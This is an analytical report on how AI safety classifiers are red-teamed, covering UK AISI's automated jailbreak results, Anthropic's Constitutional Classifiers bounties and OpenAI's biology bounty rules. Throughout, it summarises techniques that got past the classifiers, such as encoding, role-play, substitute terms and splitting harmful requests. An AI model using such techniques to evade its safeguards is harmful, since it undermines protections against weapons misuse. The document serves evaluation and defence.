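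| Target | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question | Queries used | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting | 68.0% | 80.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Running the attack costs a few hundred dollars, but developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. The search against GPT-5 also ran on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a better classifier may not be enough if it still examines one interaction at a time.

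### What hours can measure

A pass-or-fail test no longer distinguishes between systems once every system fails it. A system that testers broke in ten minutes gets the same result as one that took them seven hours, although the second would be much harder for an attacker to break.

Time can also be compared with how long attackers are likely to persist. As a rough model, suppose an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute, and the average time to a break is T. The chance that someone succeeds before giving up after time g is:

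1 − e^(−g/T)

A person who gives up after an hour succeeds more than 99% of the time if T is ten minutes, but only 13% of the time if T is seven hours. Even at seven hours, if 20 such people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, and if that person posts the jailbreak, the others no longer need to find one. The protection a long T offers therefore depends on keeping discoveries private and fixing them quickly.

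Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose a way to use such estimates. In their example, a developer hires red-teamers to estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then enters that estimate into a quantitative model of how much the assistant adds to the risk of misuse. A record of failure alone would be of very little use in such a model.

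However, hours are easy to miscount. In the Scale AI study, the average successful break took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes depending on the defence, and these averages did not follow the success rates. This may be partly because they exclude every failed attempt, and no attempt could last longer than 30 minutes. If ten testers had 30 minutes each, and two succeeded after ten minutes while eight ran out of time, the average successful break would take 10 minutes. But the team would have spent 260 minutes to get two breaks, or 130 minutes per break, which is 13 times the average for the successful attempts alone.

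Time to break also depends on what the tester starts with. A tester who has a library of past jailbreaks and a program that took months to write will record a shorter time than someone starting from nothing against the same system. Davies himself calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". A useful figure would come with the number of testers, their skills, the access and tools they had, and the hours spent by those who failed. The figure also goes out of date, and UK AISI advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks can weaken a system that was adequate at release.

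### The defenders' reply

Developers can accept that every system breaks and still object to what people conclude from it. Their best evidence is that testers can have advantages a criminal would not. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK testers who examined the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 received unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the company's safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts.

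The testers attacked in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between them. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In certain product configurations, harmful material could enter or leave without passing through moderation, a problem unrelated to the classifiers' judgement. OpenAI reports that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary user who tried it would probably lose their account.

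The automated attack of 2026 shows how much account bans could hinder an attacker. If half of the 660,000 queries against the Constitutional Classifiers had triggered a warning, and the company had closed each account after 100 warnings, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. That is a much bigger obstacle than paying $330. Bans would be a smaller obstacle for anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak, because most of the warnings come while the attacker is developing it. UK AISI therefore withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method.

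The testers' skill is a weaker objection. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours, and the Scale AI testers' difficulty with biology suggests that expertise in jailbreaking isn't always enough. But seven hours is one working day for one specialist, and a government or a well-funded criminal group can hire specialists. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should regard a defence as truly secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it, though they concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The disagreement is mostly over which attackers a developer claims to stop, and a claim about specific attackers is much easier to test than a claim that a model is "robust".

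The case for making attacks harder also depends on time. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. In the same report, it puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, which suggests how long the delay might last. If an open model has the same ability by then, an attacker can download it and remove the refusals, however many hours the closed model's guardrails would have taken to break.

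## Anthropic's bounties on its safety classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its safety classifiers since 2024, and has published estimates of their hours and much of what they found. In the first bounty, 183 people worked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, participants in a public challenge on a related system found one within a week. These results are closer than they look, because the systems and rules differed and because finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with a fairly high rate of breaks.

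### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail made of two language models that Anthropic retrained as classifiers. One classifies the user's input, and the other classifies the main model's output. They are named after their constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

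Anthropic uses the rules to generate training data. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to answer any request, writes questions across the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another language model invents new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. The researchers add harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers learn what not to block. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting real ones.

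The output classifier has to act while the main model is still writing, because users see the answer appear word by word. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Every estimate counts during training:

training loss = λ × next-token loss + sum of the errors in the estimates after each token

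The first term keeps training stable, and λ sets its weight. The second term compares each estimate with one label for the whole answer, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. During training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far, because the product can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, 117 of the answers that the output classifier stopped already contained harmful information.

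The output classifier does not receive the user's message. Attackers later made use of this.

### The automated test

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. An answer could count as a successful jailbreak if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, a less demanding standard than the bounties used.

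The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This increase of about 19 conversations could be due to chance, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

Sharma and colleagues kept some attack techniques out of the training data and tested attacks designed to get past classifiers, so this was a harder test than replaying familiar jailbreaks. No single technique got answers to all ten of the test's questions. But the test was fixed, and the researchers chose the blocking thresholds partly based on results from their own jailbreak set, so the 4.4% success rate probably understates what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

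### The first bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic opened applications for a bounty programme with *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. HackerOne, which runs bounties for many software firms, administered the programme. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, selecting them mostly by having Claude 3 Opus score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

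Testers had to use a single technique to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared each answer with a rubric, a list of key points drawn from the helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the helpful-only model's average score. Testers had a description of the system's design, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

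A simple model in the paper shows why Anthropic asked for all ten. Suppose that making a weapon takes N steps, and a single failure ruins the project:

chance of completing the project = (chance of completing one step)^N

A user has a 95% chance of success at each step with an unguarded model, and a 50% chance with a half-detailed answer. The bounty's best tester got full detail on six of the ten questions, so the researchers assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, giving a chance per step of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 7.7% with the unguarded model and 0.0002% with the guarded one, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. The paper's simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Sharma and colleagues call this an illustration. A real attacker who noticed a failed step could ask again, which would narrow the gap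 considerably.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at the half-detail mark. One seemed to, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Partial breaks were fairly common. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail mark, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report contained qualifying answers to more than five questions.

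Even the partial breaks may overstate the danger, because the researchers thought testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Testers often replaced a forbidden question with a vaguer, innocent-looking one and asked for a very long answer, which earned rubric points by including many technical terms. After reading high-scoring answers, the researchers concluded that many would be much less useful to an attacker than answers from an unguarded model.

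The prototype's false refusals are a more serious limit on the result. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Refusing that often makes any attack harder, including a gradual one that depends on a series of harmless questions. The 3,000 hours therefore show that people struggled to break a very cautious system, which reveals little about one that customers would accept.

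Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version for the same subjects that wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against several set-ups:

| Set-up | Share of sampled prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

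The improved version did better still. Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, and most of the protection came from the input classifier. However, testers wrote the prompts to beat the prototype, often changing the question so much that even the helpful-only model gave nothing harmful. Nobody in the bounty had attacked the improved version, so these results show only how it handled a fixed set of prompts.

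### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers around it.

| | First bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited people | Open to anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight levels on chemical weapons |
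| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grader during the attack |
| Highest advertised prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. A chart in Anthropic's results shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out people who did not pass it.

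Four participants cleared all eight levels in the last two days, after nobody had done so in the first five. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on 9 February that someone had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. After reviewing the entries, Anthropic decided that one team had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the participant had supplied parts of the answer to the last question and had to change the technique substantially for some others. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had advertised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and paid extra so that all four received something.

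The most successful techniques included encoding the text, role-playing and replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. A classifier that checks only the answer may be unable to identify what a replacement word stands for.

Anthropic does not give a refusal rate for the challenge system. Like the system in the automated test, it guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, so it was probably much closer to a usable product than the prototype was. If the challenge and automated-test systems were the same or nearly so, people who could adapt their attacks took less than a week to beat a design that stopped over 95% of the machine-generated attacks.

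Some rules made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from the grader when an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon might have to act on an answer to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the system.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all verdicts. Anthropic re-graded the entries of two people who had stalled on the last level, and the number of winners stayed at four.

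In a later summary of this work, Anthropic mentions a bug bounty in which testers found one universal jailbreak, apparently meaning the public challenge rather than the first bounty.

### What zero finds in 3,000 hours can show

The constant-rate model of time to break also applies to a bounty. If finds arrive independently at an average of r per hour, the chance of none in H hours is e^(−rH). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of H hours without a find would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

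e^(−rH) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ H ≈ 3 ÷ H

With H = 3,000, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one find per 1,000 hours. If the assumptions hold, the bounty is fairly good evidence against higher rates, but it cannot distinguish one find per 1,000 hours from one per million hours.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by counting the blocks of time in which each person sent at least one query. They chose the block length to match the hours reported by 69 participants. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

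| Assumed hours without a find | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| 4,720 | One per 1,570 hours |
| 7,417 | One per 2,480 hours |

People may have overstated their hours, in which case the true bound is weaker than these figures suggest.

At one find per 1,000 hours, ten people working 40-hour weeks would need two and a half weeks on average.

The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, a rate below the first bounty's upper bound. If testers had broken the prototype at the same rate, they would still have had a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, so the two results do not establish that the prototype was harder to break. The public challenge's rate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single find, with a 95% interval from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

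These calculations treat all hours of testing as equal, although testers differ in skill. If only 5% of the 3,000 hours came from people skilled enough to find a universal jailbreak, the bounty would contain 150 relevant hours, and the bound for those testers would be one find per 50 hours. The average rate could also overstate how often a novice would succeed.

Attackers also need time to learn a system. Active participants in the first bounty spent an average of 16 to 26 hours each, depending on which total is right. In a later Anthropic bounty, one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to develop. If most jailbreaks need that much practice on a particular system, 183 people working for 20 hours each are unlikely to produce one, however many hours they work in total.

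The timing of the public challenge is also evidence against a constant rate. All four winners finished on the last two of its seven days. If they had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been (2 ÷ 7)^4, or about 0.7%. Some delay was predictable because participants had to work through the levels and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, but those are further reasons not to assume a constant rate.

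Testers who work separately repeat each other's failed attempts, so 183 people working a total of 3,000 hours explore less than that total suggests. A group that pools its results should do better.

The payments also affected what testers looked for. The first bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour on the central estimate, probably less than an experienced security tester can earn elsewhere. It paid in full for half-detailed answers, so testers had little reason to seek full detail, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A bounty also counts only the jailbreaks people report, so it would miss any that the finder preferred to use or sell.

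The result also depends on what counts as a find. The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but it had nine finds, or two to three per 1,000 hours, if a find means a jailbreak that worked on at least seven of the ten questions at the half-detail mark. This comparison is rough because some of those reports may have shared a technique and some exploited the rubric.

### The later rounds

Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only round that tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before their release. The round ended on 18 May 2025. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Bug Bounty for AI Safety Defenses* places it in 2026, but Anthropic updated its announcement on 22 May 2025 to say the round was over.

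On that date, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under a stricter set of safeguards (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company now had a deployed system to defend as well as prototypes to test. Anthropic lists the bounty alongside classifiers that block answers in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. Some manually vetted users have access without the blocking.

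By March 2026, the bounty had become a standing programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, judged on a set of biology questions. Applications are open all year, and accepted testers can report a jailbreak at any time. They get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders generally learn how many jailbreaks the programme has found only if Anthropic publishes the number. Anthropic added a separate bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026, as described in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

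A standing programme suits a changing product better than a single contest because experienced testers can apply what they learned on one version to the next, as real attackers do.

### Judging an answer in context

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and had the model put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example with metaphors or substitute names. The output classifier could miss these disguised answers because it read them without the question.

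These disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive bad advice. The variation between attacks worried the researchers, because someone might find a disguise that barely reduces the model's capability.

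Their solution was an exchange classifier, which rereads the answer together with the user's message as the model writes. It increased compute use by half. To reduce this, the researchers adopted a two-stage design like OpenAI's, except that the first stage, which uses less compute, screens for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

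The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. This is a simple formula that scores the main model's internal activations, which the system has already computed. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of about 7,000 human attacks, the pair did better than either alone.

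Anthropic had human red-teamers test four versions of its safety classifiers, using eight questions each time. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Classifier cost (earlier design = 100) |
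|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None reported | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The earlier design guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as did the system in the May 2025 round, but Cunningham and colleagues do not say which programme produced the four jailbreaks.

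Anthropic estimates that the final version uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system in the 2025 paper. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the earlier design in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of that fall came before the change of design.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The same formula as before gives an upper bound of about one per 580 hours, which is weaker than the first bounty's bound because testers spent fewer hours. If the final version had been no more robust per attempt than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would still have produced no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time, and at most one high-risk break about 12% of the time.

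Changes to the bounty also complicate the comparison. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, and less for narrower ones. These changes corrected some of the first bounty's weak incentives and should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, but they may also have discouraged reports of partial jailbreaks, which the high-risk count includes.

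The two-stage version shows that results can depend heavily on who does the testing. Bounty participants reported no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found several. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI's automated attack, published the following month, also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

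### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

The 128-token fault in the first bounty was unrelated to how well the classifiers judged harm. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks. A much larger failure of this kind lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, while Anthropic was running its bounties.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure disclosed in Anthropic's own risk report. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through platforms that collect human feedback. A setting meant for internal use switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging there for around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies vetted the workers, but Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them. Bounty participants could not have found this gap, because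 they attacked a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The review found little sign of widespread misuse, though it relied on one model to recognise harmful requests.

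## OpenAI's private biology bounty and the rules on disclosure

OpenAI has offered money for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025. It has released almost nothing about what its testers found, whereas Anthropic published the number of testers, their estimated hours and the number of jailbreaks from its first bounty. Outsiders can still examine OpenAI's rules, which determine the kinds of attack the bounty is likely to find.

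### From one product to a standing programme

The first round, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and do tasks on a computer. OpenAI set ten questions on biological and chemical dangers and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) applied the same challenge to GPT-5. The third round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward.

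| Applications opened | In scope | Questions | Top reward | Reward for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | None listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

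In every round, OpenAI could also make smaller payments for partial wins. Applicants in 2025 submitted their track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI invited others from its own list of trusted testers. Everyone who was accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The 2026 challenge may have been easier because it had five questions instead of ten. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, with one try at each, it would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. OpenAI may have made up for this by choosing harder questions, but it has published neither set.

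The $10,000 prize in 2025 went to the first team that needed several prompts to cover all ten questions. The GPT-5.5 round had no equivalent prize. This is a loss because a collection of narrow jailbreaks can still help a patient attacker.

Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes, so the public announcement doesn't establish whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is also in scope.

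### One prompt from a clean chat

To win the top prize on GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, an entrant had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer every question "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". The rules for the ChatGPT agent round also required a clean chat but did not mention moderation.

This rule is a good test of whether an attack can be reused. Someone who finds a prompt that works on every question can give it to a person who knows nothing about jailbreaking. OpenAI expects anyone trying to make a biological weapon to need tailored help over many steps, so it relies on frequent refusals and bans to slow them down. A reusable prompt that triggers no moderation could avoid both the refusals and the bans.

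A clean chat also makes a claim easier to check. The result can't depend on earlier messages that the tester forgot to report, and OpenAI's staff can paste in the prompt and see whether it works.

The moderation condition means that the bounty tests more than the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail in pre-release tests, but that a classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. A bounty tester with the same result would presumably not have won the main prize.

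The public rules omit several details that affect how hard the challenge is. They do not define moderation, which could mean only a visible block or could also include a warning that only OpenAI's staff receive. They also do not specify how detailed an answer must be or who judges it, although accepted testers may get this information.

The number of tries matters even more. A jailbreak that works half the time on each question has only a 0.1% chance of working on all ten questions if the tester gets one try at each. With five independent tries at each question, the chance rises to 73%, so a win would be much weaker evidence that the prompt is reliable.

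### Do the rules admit multi-turn attacks?

Taken literally, the one-prompt rule excludes most multi-turn attacks. A Crescendo attack depends on the model's replies, so there is no single prompt to submit. A many-shot attack would qualify because the whole invented dialogue fits in one message. A tester could also try to compress a multi-turn conversation into a single prompt, as Ha and colleagues did, but would first have to find a conversation that worked.

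The rules don't specify whether a tester may send the jailbreak, ask a question and then press for more detail in follow-up messages. A multi-turn jailbreak might earn a smaller award as a partial win. The July 2026 announcement doesn't repeat the one-prompt rule and refers only to universal jailbreaks that defeat a "predefined" challenge, so the current programme may be more flexible than the earlier rounds.

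If the old rule still applies, the bounty gives testers little reason to try the approach OpenAI considers most likely. The company's threat model for biology centres on "persistent probing" for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. Detecting someone who spreads such questions over a long conversation or several chats requires a monitor that covers the whole conversation or all the chats together. A contest for single prompts does little to test that kind of monitor.

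OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's own multi-turn tests, in which automated attackers adjust their strategy as the conversation goes on. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of the model's training. But the test covers only the model, not the classifiers that protect the product.

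Neither kind of test shows how the complete system responds to a gradual attack on a biology question. OpenAI's automated attackers can hold a conversation, but their tests leave out the classifiers. The bounty includes the classifiers but requires testers to succeed with a single prompt.

Private red-teamers may fill some of this gap. Four organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, using both human and automated methods on an interface that behaved like the product. OpenAI does not disclose whether these organisations' biology tests ran over several turns.

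Evidence from cybersecurity suggests such tests would be worthwhile. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent. The biology safeguards may be stronger, but a single-prompt contest is a poor way to test whether they have the same weakness.

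A bounty could accept multi-turn attacks and still require reproducible results. OpenAI could pay for a written method that its staff can follow on every question, within a fixed number of turns and restarts. Checking a claim would take longer, and the rules would need to set a minimum success rate because two people following the same method might get different results.

### The public bounties

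OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bug bounty, launched in 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that the company argued these problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It asked people to report them through a different form.

The public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March, accepts some of these problems but still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI refers researchers to its occasional private campaigns instead. It will not pay, for example, for jailbreaks that result in rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn.

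The programme concentrates on AI agents. Testers can report prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, or cases where an agent takes a harmful action. OpenAI also pays for reports of proprietary information leaks and of ways to evade account bans. Ban evasion is relevant to biology because an attacker who can keep opening new accounts has less to fear from the monitoring that the private bounty barely tests.

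A reported hijack must work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce, but the threshold is high for an attack that can reach many people. If 10,000 agents read a popular web page with a planted instruction that hijacks 5% of them, the attack would hijack about 500 agents and still fall far below the threshold.

Small samples also make the threshold difficult to apply. A test that required at least five successes in ten trials would reject 38% of reports of attacks that truly work half the time. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many trials it runs.

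Rewards for ordinary security flaws can be much higher. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added bonuses for clear reports and repeat contributors, which can bring the total for one exceptional finding to $172,000.

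The $172,000 reward is for an exceptional security finding that earns every bonus. The base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform is normally at most $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI values software security more than three times as highly as biological safety. Still, someone with the skills for both might prefer the security bounty, which pays for many more kinds of flaw.

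### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI does not appear to have published the result of any biology bounty round. Its July 2026 announcement gives no results from the three earlier rounds, and neither do the safeguards sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards. Timing explains part of this, since the GPT-5.5 card came out on the day the GPT-5.5 bounty opened and the GPT-5.6 card came out 18 days before testing in that bounty ended. It doesn't explain why results from 2025 are missing.

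The larger reward is weak evidence of how the earlier rounds went. OpenAI might have doubled it because nobody had won, because someone had won too easily, or because jailbreaking a more capable model would be more serious.

OpenAI has published summaries of other outside tests. For GPT-5.5, it reports that the final version of its safeguards blocked every verified high-severity biology jailbreak from its red-teaming campaigns. This doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one, and the summary doesn't say how many testers took part or how many hours they worked.

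For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also published what it calls an early result on harder biology tasks. Red-teamers attempted six tasks that OpenAI created from scenarios involving novel threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. The tasks concern abilities beyond those OpenAI believes the model has.

UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 before release, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. As in its tests of GPT-5, the testers had inside information that real attackers lack.

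OpenAI published these failures without publishing the prompts. It could do the same for the biology bounty.

### The case for vetting and secrecy

If a jailbreak produces a correct answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that answer remains dangerous after OpenAI blocks the prompt. A web browser exploit, by contrast, loses most of its value once people install the fix. The argument for keeping such answers secret may therefore apply indefinitely.

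The questions can also be sensitive, because they may reveal which steps in making a weapon OpenAI's experts consider hardest and which information would most help someone build one. OpenAI withholds the details of its threat scenarios for similar reasons, although it shares them with selected outside experts.

Keeping the jailbreak itself secret gives OpenAI time to respond. The company may need to retrain a classifier or change its policies, then check that the fix doesn't block ordinary biology. If a tester published the prompt on the first day, anyone could use it in the meantime.

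Vetting addresses a different risk. An honest tester and a would-be attacker can look the same from their messages alone, because both are trying to get forbidden answers. Checking people's identities and past work doesn't guarantee good intentions, but it is safer than offering $50,000 to anyone who can extract them. It also helps OpenAI find testers who know enough biology to recognise a useful answer.

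### The case against

The company that built the safeguards also chooses who tests them, which can cause problems even without bad faith. It may invite people it already knows, or prefer applicants who are unlikely to criticise it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff improved their chances of joining its access programmes. Others might never receive a reply. The evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so it doesn't show how common the problem was, and practices may have changed since 2024.

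OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement is also broad. It covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and the public descriptions give no end date. A tester who answered all five questions apparently couldn't even reveal that the safeguards had failed.

This could leave other companies exposed, because some jailbreaks also work on their models. The Crescendo researchers warned five companies before they published, but a tester bound by OpenAI's agreement would seem to need OpenAI's permission to warn Anthropic or Google. Those companies may therefore depend on OpenAI to pass the warning on.

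Outsiders also cannot make the rough calculations that were possible for Anthropic's bounty, because OpenAI has released neither the hours nor the number of breaks.

There are strong arguments for keeping the questions, the answers and any prompt that still works secret, but the arguments are much weaker for summary statistics. OpenAI could publish the number of active testers, their estimated hours, the number of full and partial breaks, and the time it took to fix each one. A report that someone had succeeded might encourage attackers, but OpenAI already accepted that risk when it published UK AISI's results.

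An independent reviewer with access to the confidential records could check those totals. This would be more useful than OpenAI's figures alone, because the number of "universal" jailbreaks depends on how strictly the company judges each answer.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who find flaws outside an official programme risk having their accounts suspended. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service for popular systems generally prohibited jailbreaks, whatever the person's motives. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

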